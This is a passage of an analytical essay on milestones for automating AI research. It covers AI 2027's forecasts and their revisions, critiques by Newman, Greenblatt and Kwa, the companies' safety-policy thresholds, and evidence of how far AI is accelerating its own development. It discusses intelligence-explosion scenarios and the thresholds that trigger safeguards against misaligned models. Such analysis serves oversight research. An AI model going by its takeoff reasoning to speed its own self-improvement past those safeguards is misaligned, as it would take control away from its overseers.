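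The forecast gives an 80% interval of 0.04 to 56 years for the gap between SAR and SIAR, but the 56 is probably a misprint. By the formula, 380 human-only years should take about 6 years, which also fits the forecast's upper date of 2034 for an SIAR much better than 56 years does.

The simulation's median date for ASI is April 2028, thirteen months after the SC, although the median lengths of the three gaps between them add up to only nine months. The median total is longer because each gap could be many times longer than its median but at most a few months shorter.

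FutureSearch's forecasters thought people would need only 11.5 years to get from SAR to SIAR without AI, but still expected it to take a year with AI's help. That implies an average speed-up of about 12 times, compared with about 60 times in Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast.

Keeping the multipliers fixed makes the simulation look more certain than it should. If the SAR's multiplier were 8, the low end of its range, and the SIAR's were still ten times that, the second gap would take 0.93 years instead of 0.30. Progress would still be very fast, but a company or government would have eleven months to react instead of less than four.

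### Measuring twice the gap

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project redefined the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) in terms of standard deviations, a measure of how far someone is from the average. The forecaster imagines an unlimited number of researchers hired by the same company on parallel Earths, finds the percentage of them that the AI surpasses, and converts it to standard deviations as if skill followed a bell curve. An SIAR has to be twice as far above the best real researcher as that researcher is above the median.

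In a company of 1,000 researchers, the best is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) would be about 9.3 above it. In a company of 100, the best is about 2.3 above the median and an SIAR would be about 7.0 above. An AI 8 standard deviations above the median would therefore be superintelligent at the smaller company but not at the larger one, even if both companies hired from the same pool and the AI did identical work at each.

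Only about one researcher in 10²⁰ would reach 9.3 standard deviations, so data on real people can't show what such a researcher would be like. The procedure also fails if the AI is better than any possible human. Such an AI surpasses 100% of the imagined researchers, which converts to infinitely many standard deviations, so it qualifies however small its lead is.

The April definition compares the value of people's work instead of using percentiles, but it needs a way to extend that scale beyond the best human. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the logarithm of this value follows a bell curve. They concede that the lower half probably doesn't fit this curve, because companies reject weak applicants. For the upper half, they rely on their poll and on the high salaries of top researchers, and see no sign that skill levels off near the top.

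They also guess that among the people of a thousand or a million Earths, someone would have research taste about 10 times better than today's best, which roughly describes an SIAR. Their own assumptions give a smaller number. If each of a million Earths had a company of 1,000 researchers, the best of that billion would be about 6 standard deviations above the median, well short of 9.3. If the best researcher at one company is 3.25 times as good as the median, the best of the billion would be about 3 times as good as that researcher.

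Research skill varies among people, and the value of their work is a reasonable way to compare them. But research skill may not be a single quantity, since one researcher may be very good at spotting a flawed experiment and poor at choosing a direction. Neither definition gives a company a test it could run to tell whether its AI is an SIAR.

### Newman's objections

Steve Newman, a software engineer best known for Writely, which became Google Docs, calls a 2,000-fold speed-up "pricing to perfection" in his LessWrong post *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. Under Amdahl's law, such a speed-up is impossible if more than 0.05% of the original work, or one hour in a 2,000-hour working year, still goes at human speed.

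Newman thinks AI research includes far more than designing, running and analysing experiments. People also collect and clean data, design tests, manage training runs and check models for safety. Subjects such as law and business planning may each need their own methods and experts. If AI remains bad at a few of these activities, those few will delay the rest.

Newman also rejects Kokotajlo and Lifland's argument that better research taste can get around Amdahl's law. He replies that the argument treats progress as the product of two factors, whereas real research has many, and better choices can't make up for every slow step. He adds that each guess in the forecast depends on the one before, so people should trust the result less than any single guess.

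Ryan Greenblatt, who did not co-write AI 2027, gave the best reply. As Newman reports in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, Greenblatt argued that the definitions already rule out such weak spots, because an AI that performs poorly on any essential research task is not yet an SAR. In the comments, Newman had given an example in which AI doesn't meaningfully help with 1% of the work, which limits progress to 100 times its normal speed. Greenblatt answered that an SAR would do even that 1% at 30 times human speed, which raises the limit to 3,000 times.

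Newman accepted that he had misread the milestone and withdrew his original objection. But he now thought people might need longer to reach a SAR, because a broader one is also harder to build. In the formula, this changes H instead of the multipliers. If people needed 12 years instead of 4 to turn an SC into an SAR, the gap would take 1.2 years instead of 0.40.

Greenblatt expected a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to be at least competitive with the best human experts at practically everything except vision. If he is right, an SAR is close to AGI in Davidson's sense, and "researcher" is a misleading name for it, as Newman complained. Lifland said the definition was meant to cover everything researchers and engineers at AI companies do to make AI better at AI research, probably excluding data collection. He admitted he hadn't put much effort into defining the list of tasks, but he thought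 the list mattered less than Newman believed, partly because long coding projects already require the same vague judgments as research.

That argument is plausible, but it doesn't replace a list. Without a list, two people can agree that an AI is a superb experimenter and still disagree about whether it is a superhuman AI researcher (SAR).

Scarce experiments are a separate problem. However the milestone is defined, even an AI that is better than people at every task has to learn from a limited number of experiments. One commenter thought the best employee at an AI company might be 10 times as good as the median at using compute, which would make an SIAR 100 times as good as the best. Kokotajlo and Lifland's poll implies a factor of about 10. The multiplier of 250 depends on this factor, for which the evidence is a few opinions about human researchers.

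### Leaving the laboratory

Newman's later Second Thoughts article, *When Decades Become Days*, objects that AI 2027 leaves no time for feedback from the real world. Waymo has spent many years testing self-driving cars on real roads and still ran into surprises. When it rented a car park in San Francisco for idle cars, they honked at one another in the middle of the night. The objection is weaker for the SAR and SIAR, because an AI company can test most improvements to AI research on its own computers. It matters most for ASI, which also has to be far better than the best biologist and the best manager, and can learn from a simulated laboratory or business only what the simulation gets right. Kokotajlo and Lifland allow half a jump for all the other cognitive tasks, which looks too small.

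The short gaps also leave little time for training. The forecast puts two months between SIAR and ASI, less than a large training run can take. In the scenario, the company mostly avoids this delay by continuing to train its existing models instead of training new ones from scratch. That works only if the improvements don't require a fundamentally different model, and Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest AI researchers might find much better designs than present neural networks.

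However, the forecast also leaves out new chips, which would speed up progress. This matters little if the whole takeoff lasts a year. But in the slower cases, where a single gap lasts a decade or more, a company would have far more computing power by the end, so the forecast probably overestimates how long the slowest takeoffs would last.

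## The automated coder and other revisions of the AI 2027 milestones

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the superhuman coder (SC) with an easier milestone, the automated coder (AC), which only has to do the work of the coders a company already employs. The project also revised the later milestones and built a new forecasting model, the AI Futures Model, around them.

| Field | April 2025 | December 2025 |
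|---|---|---|
| Coding | SC: 30 times as many agents as research engineers, each 30 times as fast as the best engineer, on 5% of the company's compute | AC: as productive without people as the whole coding staff without AI, on 5% of compute |
| AI research | SAR: does the best researcher's whole job 30 times as fast, with 30 times as many agents as researchers | SAR: research taste equal to that of a staff who all match the top researcher, on 1% of compute; must also be an AC |
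| AI research beyond the human range | SIAR: as fast and numerous as the SAR, with twice the gap between best and median researcher | SIAR: the same gap in standard deviations, within the SAR's compute limits |
| Remote work in general | No milestone | Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI): could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States |
| Superintelligence | ASI: twice the gap between best and median professional, at every cognitive task | ASI: the same gap in 95% of US remote jobs |

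A company with 400 research engineers would need to run 12,000 agents to have an SC, whereas an AC requires only enough agents to do those engineers' work. If each agent worked 30 times as fast as an average engineer, 14 might be enough. With Lifland's estimates, the new model's median was late 2030 for an AC and 2032 for the old SC.

The April forecast assigned a progress multiplier to each milestone, so it had to specify the speed and number of the agents. The new model calculates the multiplier, now called uplift, at every level of ability, so a milestone only has to mark one of those levels. The limit on compute still matters, because an AI that could replace the staff only by using the chips meant for experiments would be of little use. The SAR gets a smaller share of compute than the AC because companies now spend less human labour on choosing experiments than on coding.

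For both the AC and the SAR, the forecaster imagines the AI placed in a present-day company and compares it with people working without AI help, which settles a question the written definition of the SC left open. The AC has to match the company's existing coders, while the SAR has to match a staff made up of the best researchers.

### Dismissing the engineers

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) restates the automated coder milestone as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A reader objected that no company will ever face this choice, and that either option would probably ruin a company that wasn't already far past the milestone. The reader also couldn't tell whether the milestone meant that losing the engineers would be a catastrophe, a setback or no loss at all. The AI Futures Project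 acknowledged these weaknesses but replied that all the alternatives it had considered seemed worse.

The AI Futures Project also describes the automated coder (AC) as "full automation of coding", which is misleading. Kokotajlo estimates that by the time AI reaches this milestone, engineers with AI will code about 20 times as fast as engineers without it. To qualify, AI working alone only has to match engineers working without AI, so a company that dismissed its engineers at that point could lose up to 95% of its coding speed.

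Greenblatt separates the two ideas in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). He uses Cotra's term "parity" for the point at which an organization would lose less by dismissing all its people than by going back to the AI of 2020. He counts AI research as fully automated when dismissing everyone would slow it by only about 5%. In early 2026 he gave a 30% chance of parity in AI research by the end of 2028 and about a 26% chance of full automation. If the two points are that close, the ambiguity in the lay-off test won't shift the date by much.

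### Research taste as a quantity of its own

The AI Futures Model uses the same formulas throughout, but the milestones divide it into three stages:

1. Up to the AC: the model extrapolates METR's time horizons and adjusts for slower growth in chips and staff, for AI's help with research, and for the possibility that each doubling is easier than the last.
2. From the AC to the SAR: the speed depends on how much fast coding helps when experiments are scarce, how good the AI's research taste already is, and how quickly it improves.
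3. After the SAR: AI improves itself without human researchers until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

Coding and research taste needed separate quantities because a shortage of experiments limits how much abundant coding can add to progress, whereas better taste gets more out of each experiment. The AI Futures Project therefore expects research taste to drive any software intelligence explosion.

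Taste alone can produce an explosion only if each doubling of uplift takes less time than the one before. In the April 2025 model, each took about 0.7 times as long, so progress exploded. In the new model, each takes 1.2 times as long in the median case, and doublings get faster in only 38% of simulations. An SAR therefore no longer implies an explosion, and in the median case a rapid takeoff also needs more chips.

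The estimate is sensitive to the rate at which AI improves at research taste, which Kokotajlo set at 3.0 and Lifland at 2.1. Changing only this figure from Kokotajlo's to Lifland's lengthens the median time from AC to ASI from 1 year to 1.75 years. Both based their guesses on how quickly AI had passed through the human range in other skills. In August 2026 Lifland raised his figure to 2.3 because of direct evidence from an evaluation by P-Zero Research. Its preliminary results put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts on research-taste tasks, but this evidence is limited to tasks with checkable answers.

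The AI Futures Project also concluded that its earlier model had overstated what AI contributes before it reaches a coding milestone. That model counted only labour as an input to software progress and left out experiment compute. It also assumed that an AI halfway to the SC, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute, would provide half of the SC's speed-up on a logarithmic scale. About half of the excess speed-up came from this assumption, and the other half came from the programming error that Lifland and Jurkovic reported.

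### Ninety-five per cent of remote jobs

The AI Futures Project defines TED-AI as AI that equals or beats the best human experts at "virtually all" cognitive tasks. One reader complained that "virtually" made the definition useless, since the last few per cent of tasks might be by far the hardest. The December model has a more exact test. Given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, the AI must be able to automate 95% of present-day remote jobs in the United States. It doesn't have to do them all at once, because there may be too few chips, but it must be able to do any tenth of them using half of the country's AI compute.

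The three months give the AI time to learn how a particular workplace operates. Using jobs as they exist today keeps the target from moving, but it has the same drawback as Davidson's fixed list of tasks.

Greenblatt worries that the test is weaker than the idea behind it. He would also require the AI to beat human experts at remote work in every reasonably important field of research. His addition is sensible because an AI can automate a job by matching the people who hold it, and most of them are not top experts. The jobs it may fail at could also include the most important ones for research.

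The definition of ASI also needed adjusting because it depends on the median professional, who may be much more skilled in a small, selective profession than in a large one. The AI Futures Project therefore imagines that everyone who took the SAT, an American university entrance test, had trained for the job, and uses the median of that group.

### Levels of research labour

Greenblatt had proposed TED-AI as the third of four levels in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, before AI 2027 appeared. His version also had to be at least twice as fast as top experts and cost no more than five times as much. He defined the two levels below it by how much AI multiplies research labour. A "3x AI" is as useful to an AI company as having its employees work three times as fast, if the company spends as much on running the AI as on salaries. The baseline is the AI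 publicly available in January 2023, and the company gets some time, perhaps six months, to adapt.

| Level | Roughly as smart as | Task length | Speed of all AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x AI | A weak junior engineer, though faster and far more knowledgeable | 4 hours | 1.6 times |
| 10x AI | The median engineer at a leading AI company | 2 days | 3.2 times |
| TED-AI | A top expert in virtually every field | Over a year | About 15 times |

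The fourth level is AI that greatly surpasses people at everything. Greenblatt marks all of these figures as rough guesses.

He measures labour because people who agree about an AI's ability often disagree about how far scarce compute holds research back. To convert a labour multiplier m into a speed-up of all AI progress, he assumes that software accounts for two fifths of progress and that a share t of the gain is lost to scarce compute:

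speed-up = 3/5 + 2/5 · (1 + (m − 1)(1 − t))

With m = 3 and t = 25%, this gives 1.6. The loss grows as labour gets faster, and his figure for a 10x AI implies a loss of about 39%.

A commenter objected that companies train reasoning models with the help of other models, which generate data and grade answers. Without those models, even a staff working at double speed might have been unable to build the same systems, so the AI of that time might already have counted as more than a 2x AI. Greenblatt replied that he meant to count only work that employees would otherwise do or typically do, and admitted that this made the definition less precise. The commenter then pointed out the opposite risk, that an AI could be mediocre at ordinary staff work but so good at mass-producing training environments that it started an intelligence explosion while its official multiplier was below 2. Greenblatt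 also later wished he had included full automation of AI research as a separate level.

### A model that never reaches 100%

Thomas Kwa left out the end point altogether in a METR note of February 2026. His model has 8 parameters where the AI Futures Model has 33, and it follows the share f of AI research tasks that AI can automate:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

f = σ(v · (log(C·S) − log E))

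S is software efficiency and S′ its rate of increase, L is human labour, C is compute, and E is the effective compute at which AI can automate half of the tasks. The exponents α and ζ are the returns to labour and compute, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. σ is an S-shaped curve that approaches 1 without reaching it, and v determines how quickly automation increases as AI improves. Dividing L by 1 − f applies Amdahl's law.

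Kwa's median date for more than 99% automation is late 2032, though elsewhere the note gives mid-2032. At 99%, automation multiplies effective labour by 100, but if α is 0.25, this raises research output by a factor of only 3.2. Kwa still expects output to be 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035, with growth in compute contributing more than growth in labour.

In the AI Futures Model, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows a similar curve with a ceiling of 105%, so it passes 100% at a definite level of ability. The AI Futures Project argues that a ceiling of exactly 100% would unrealistically leave people better at some important coding tasks forever. Kwa finds 105% somewhat arbitrary. Both points are right, and the choice of ceiling affects how capable AI must be to do all coding. With a ceiling of 105%, AI reaches that point when the same curve with a ceiling of 100% would be at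 about 95%. With a ceiling of 101%, that figure would be about 99%.

Kwa doesn't separate coding from research taste, so his model can't show whether a company has reached an AC or an SAR. He also avoids time horizons. He found that the AI Futures Model's date for an AC could move from 2028 to 2049 depending on how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon is than the one before.

### One year or 125

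In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he required for an automated coder, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Lifland required 125 years, though in 2025 he had required only 10 for the superhuman coder, a harder milestone.

The AI Futures Project attributes the disagreement mainly to Kokotajlo thinking that an AC can be less reliable and that the tasks it has to do are shorter. The task lengths differ partly because the two forecasters count time differently when many people work on a task in parallel. Yet raising the required time horizon from 1 year to 125 years delays the AC by only 14 months in the model, because the requirement matters less if the horizon grows faster and faster, as in the SC forecast.

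Another problem, Greenblatt found, is that the horizon depends on the kind of coding. He looked at large software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas, such as writing a replacement for an existing program. As of March 2026, he estimated that AI had a horizon of between a month and several years on such tasks, at a 50% success rate. That was about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, though he had expected it to be only 4 times as long. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, he thought the horizon was a third to a half as long as on METR's.

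The AI does so well on checkable tasks because it can write its own tests and correct the program until it passes them. A bad decision wastes some time but rarely ruins the project. The AI must be able to check the result itself; it is not enough that the company can check it during training. Greenblatt sees a drop in ability on tasks that only the company can check, and this drop is much larger than the further drop on tasks that are hard for anyone to check.

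He tried this on two software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years of work. After an hour or two of his written guidance, the AI completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them, though the code was low quality. On a difficult but easy-to-check AI research task, it made between a few days' and just over a week's progress, because it was poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue. These were one person's informal trials, and he kept the task details private.

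Coding in AI research therefore divides again, into two kinds of work. In the first, AI can build an internal tool or an optimized version of an experiment from a precise specification, and test the result cheaply. The second, which includes most research at AI companies, requires expensive experiments, or judgment about what to build and whether the result is any good. An AI could finish year-long projects of the first kind and still be far from an AC, so a one-year horizon has no clear meaning without a description of the tasks.

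### Measuring uplift instead

By August 2026 the forecasters preferred coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's engineers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If u is today's uplift, U the uplift at the AC and d the doubling time, the wait is

d · log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5 months, which gives a wait of 21 months and puts the AC in May 2028. If the AC corresponded to an uplift of 32, the median in the full model, it would arrive less than four months later. This low sensitivity to the assumed uplift is the method's main advantage, because nobody has to choose between one year and 125 years.

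Its weakness is that nobody knows today's uplift. A METR study estimated it at between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic staff in April 2026 gave an average of 4, which is probably too high. With Kokotajlo's other figures, the automated coder would arrive in spring 2029 if the uplift is 1.2 and in autumn 2027 if it is 4.

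The forecasters also extrapolated AI revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates for the AC. Kokotajlo found this reassuring. It is weak support, because the same people chose the settings for each method and admitted that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Their median dates for the AC, after adjusting for factors outside the model, changed as follows:

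| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Halstead | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | – | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | – | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2029 | January 2030 |

The August forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Even so, Lifland's 80% interval runs from June 2027 to October 2070.

The forecasters then changed their minds because of METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used the report to calculate that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. That speedup requires a labour multiplier of about 3.3 under Greenblatt's conversion with a loss of 25%. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the August model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. If METR is right, the forecasters had overcorrected when they lowered their estimate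 of how much AI helps before it can do all the coding.

They now focus on the SAR, which they describe as roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best researchers without AI. All of them think it will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. Lifland's median for the SAR had been about 2030, but it fell to February 2027 when they kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

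In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks the forecasters are right to expect an SAR sooner but puts the chance of one in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Naam objects that from June to October, the length of tasks that OpenAI's models completed with 80% success in the company's own work grew much more slowly than in AI 2027. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that METR's estimate relies on scores from well-specified tests. Such tests favour checkable tasks, on which Greenblatt found AI strongest, so part of the acceleration may be limited to those tasks. An SAR also needs research taste, and in spring 2026 Greenblatt thought that AI's taste and judgment were improving substantially more slowly than its general ability to carry out tasks.

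## Milestones the AI companies set for themselves

AI companies have their own milestones, which can have consequences, whereas the AI Futures Project can't make a company do anything when AI reaches a milestone it has defined. Some company milestones are thresholds in a safety policy, at which the company has promised to take precautions. Others are goals the company is trying to reach.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all have thresholds for AI research. The versions in force at the end of 2025 contained these:

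| Company | Threshold | What the company promised |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" | Stronger security, and a written case that the risks from a model with misaligned goals are acceptable |
| Anthropic | AI causes "dramatic acceleration", such as two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace in one year | Security that could stop governments from stealing the model |
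| OpenAI (High) | AI helps as much as giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024 | Security controls that meet OpenAI's High standard |
| OpenAI (Critical) | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
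| Google DeepMind (acceleration) | AI has led to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Stronger security, and a safety review before wide use inside the company |
| Google DeepMind (automation) | AI can do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost | The same review, and a higher level of security |

Anthropic's speed threshold is a doubling, while OpenAI's is five times the pace of 2024. Google DeepMind gave a doubling as its example in February 2025 and left the number out in September. Even a superhuman coder might fall short of OpenAI's threshold, since Kokotajlo and Lifland's fivefold multiplier applies only to software progress.

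Anthropic expressed its threshold in effective compute, which it estimated had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. Compressing two years of progress into one would therefore mean growth of about 1,000-fold in that year (35² is 1,225). Growth in effective compute includes growth in chips, so Anthropic could get closer to the threshold just by spending more.

The thresholds based on jobs are harder to apply. OpenAI compares its researchers with how they worked in 2024, so its baseline is fixed. Anthropic didn't tie its entry-level researcher to a particular year, so the threshold rises if AI takes over the simplest work and the company starts hiring only people who can do more. Google DeepMind's phrase "any team" could mean that AI can replace at least one team or that it can replace every team, and those abilities might be years apart.

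### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The new version concerns AI that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large teams of top researchers. For AI research, the main sign of this is a doubled pace of progress. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports, in which it argues that the risks from its models are low enough. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

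Anthropic's first risk report still relied partly on the old comparison with a junior researcher. METR (2026) concluded that the report's section on automated research did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic's claim about entry-level researchers rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, although earlier METR research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

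METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that progress could accelerate substantially before full automation. This is a serious weakness in any threshold based on replacing a person. If AI made every researcher at a company three times as productive, progress could speed up a great deal while AI still couldn't do one junior researcher's whole job. A threshold based on the pace of progress would catch this case, but the company would have to measure its own pace.

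### OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced two goals in October 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. By September 2026 the company wanted an AI that could assist with research at the level of an intern, and by March 2028 it wanted a stronger AI researcher.

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition specifies the work fairly well, but it doesn't set a success rate, speed or cost, and it allows any amount of human direction. An agent that occasionally completed a three-day task, with a researcher correcting it along the way, could qualify.

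OpenAI's figures suggest that agents needed a lot of correcting. Over the previous six months, researchers had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Even the longest of those tasks would take a person one working day rather than a few days. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and counted only tasks whose outcome it could determine. That probably excludes some of the most open-ended research, where it is hard to tell whether an agent succeeded.

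Most of the other evidence concerns how much OpenAI's researchers use agents:

- Spending: by mid-August the median researcher, ranked by use of agents, used over $600 worth of AI a day at public prices, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. Someone at the 90th percentile used over $7,000 a day.
- Running time: agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June their total running time had been less than that of the people.
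- Experiments: the number for each person who ran any was the highest since records began in January 2025, though OpenAI's computing power had also grown a lot.

The 3.1 workdays come to about 25 hours, so one agent running day and night for each researcher at work would almost produce this figure. As eWeek points out, the figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

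The most convincing evidence is that researchers asked one another for help less often. Several teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts also declined in one of the main technical support channels, and OpenAI found no sign that the questions had moved to another channel run by people. Collecting these data didn't require anyone to judge the quality of an agent's work. They show that agents are good at fixing broken experiments, which saves a lot of time, but not that agents can do research. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote.

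The goal for March 2028 is vaguer. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. OpenAI doesn't specify which human researchers the AI has to match or how much of their job it has to do. It could therefore meet its goal with a system that does much less than Aschenbrenner's automated researcher, which does the entire job.

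OpenAI could also build a much more capable researcher than its goal requires. A superhuman one would meet one of the tests for Critical capability in OpenAI's 2025 framework, which would then require the company to stop development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI has a deadline for the researcher but hasn't set one for these safeguards. It admits that it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and promises to slow down or stop if the risk becomes unacceptable.

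### How much of the work Claude leads

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of its AI research Claude does. It isn't a milestone itself, but it could show how close the company is to one. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the levels that matter most at present:

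- AL3, "collaborates": AI does large portions of a task under close human direction.
- AL4, "leads": AI does most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises.
- AL5: AI identifies a problem, decides what to do about it, and develops, tests and deploys a solution by itself.

Claude led less than 1% of the work in February. Its share rose to 1% in March, 3% in April, 12% in May, 14% in June, 22% in July and 26% in August, according to the website Globaia. By August Claude was collaborating on or leading more than 90% of the work, but it had not reached AL5 in any of it.

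To calculate these shares, Anthropic divided its research into 378 kinds of task and had Claude rate them from Slack messages and other internal records. Having a model rate its own contribution is risky, so Anthropic compared the ratings with those of its staff. Globaia reports that Claude and a staff member gave exactly the same rating 59% of the time, while two staff members did so 35% of the time. This is good evidence that Claude was at least as consistent as the staff, but it also shows that people who do the work often disagree about who leads it.

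Claude's ratings were within one level of the staff's 97% of the time, but this is weak evidence that Claude could tell the levels apart. More than 90% of the work in August was at AL3 or AL4, so a rater who always answered AL3 would have been within one level on nearly all of it. The 26% figure depends on how accurately Claude distinguished those two levels. If Claude had rated a tenth of the AL3 work as AL4 and made no mistakes in the other direction, the true share would be about 19%. An error of that size would not explain the rise since February unless Claude's standards also changed.

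The index also doesn't measure how much each task matters. Epoch AI, which developed the scale, applied it to 62 tasks at leading AI companies in June 2026. According to Globaia's summary of the ratings, AI already led in writing code, generating training data and launching training runs, but it only helped people think when they chose what to work on, divided up the computing power or decided what to release. Claude could therefore lead most of the work at Anthropic before it made any of those decisions. Identifying Bostrom's crossover would require knowing how much each task contributed to the next model.

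Epoch AI described its ratings as best guesses, and one of them is difficult to compare with OpenAI's data. OpenAI's agents succeeded at launching training runs only 35% of the time when they worked alone. AI could still "lead" that task in Epoch AI's sense if it usually does most of the work, even if a person often has to step in. A "leads" rating is therefore weak evidence of how well AI would do the task alone.

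### An outside test of the research itself

Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers gave a similar result.

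Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training. The judges were also independent of the companies that made the models. But two papers are a very small sample, and authors who have already answered a question one way may judge a different approach too harshly. Anthropic and OpenAI had also released stronger models by the autumn. The result still fits the companies' own data, in which AI carries out a great deal of research and people decide what is worth doing and whether it worked.

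It also shows that the share of the work agents do doesn't measure whether the result is good enough to approve. Those agents did about as much as AL4 requires, going from a high-level question to a finished experiment, but the person whose only remaining task was to approve the result rejected it.

### More code than progress

Claude wrote over 80% of Anthropic's code in May 2026, which is the company's most quoted figure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* adds that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter, on average, as they did between 2021 and 2025. The company's research hasn't necessarily sped up eightfold, because AI may write longer code than people would, or code that nobody would have bothered to write. People also have to check the code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this review has become the bottleneck.

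Employees' own estimates are higher still. In informal Slack polls, staff who used the best internal model estimated they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, The Indian Express reports. That was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

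The measured change in the models is much smaller than either figure. According to the slopes Globaia gives for METR's estimate, Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on the company's benchmark index before October 2025 and about 29 afterwards, roughly 1.9 times as many. The safety thresholds concern how fast AI improves, and the estimates shrink from 12 to 8 to 1.9 as they get closer to measuring that. Counting code would therefore tell a company little about whether it had crossed such a threshold.

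### Just under a factor of two

Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of research, so an estimate of 1.9 puts the company just below it. Anthropic's own estimates moved towards the threshold over the autumn. In its public risk report of August, the company acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. It reported no sustained doubling in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites that card's estimate as at least 1.5, and the estimate in the card for the smaller Haiku 5.5 was 1.7. According to Infobae, METR's November figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

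The public version of the August report was also more confident than the private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes METR's comparison of the two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public report understated the acceleration overall.

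The difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless when the 95% interval for METR's later estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8. The answer also depends on several choices that have nothing to do with how good the AI is:

- Cause: METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. This is why the AI Futures Project credits AI with a factor of only 1.7, which is short of a doubling.
- Models: adding other companies' models to the trend lowers the acceleration from 1.9 to 1.4. Globaia reports that METR saw two explanations. Anthropic might have been catching up after trailing its rivals in 2025, or the rivals might have tuned their earlier models more closely to the tests.
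- Baseline: METR compared the present with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's 2025 policy used the average for 2018 to 2024. Infobae notes METR's warning that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration since then.
- Duration: nobody can tell whether a doubling is "sustained" until it has lasted for some time, so a threshold that requires this will always come late. OpenAI's requirement of several months at Critical has the same drawback.

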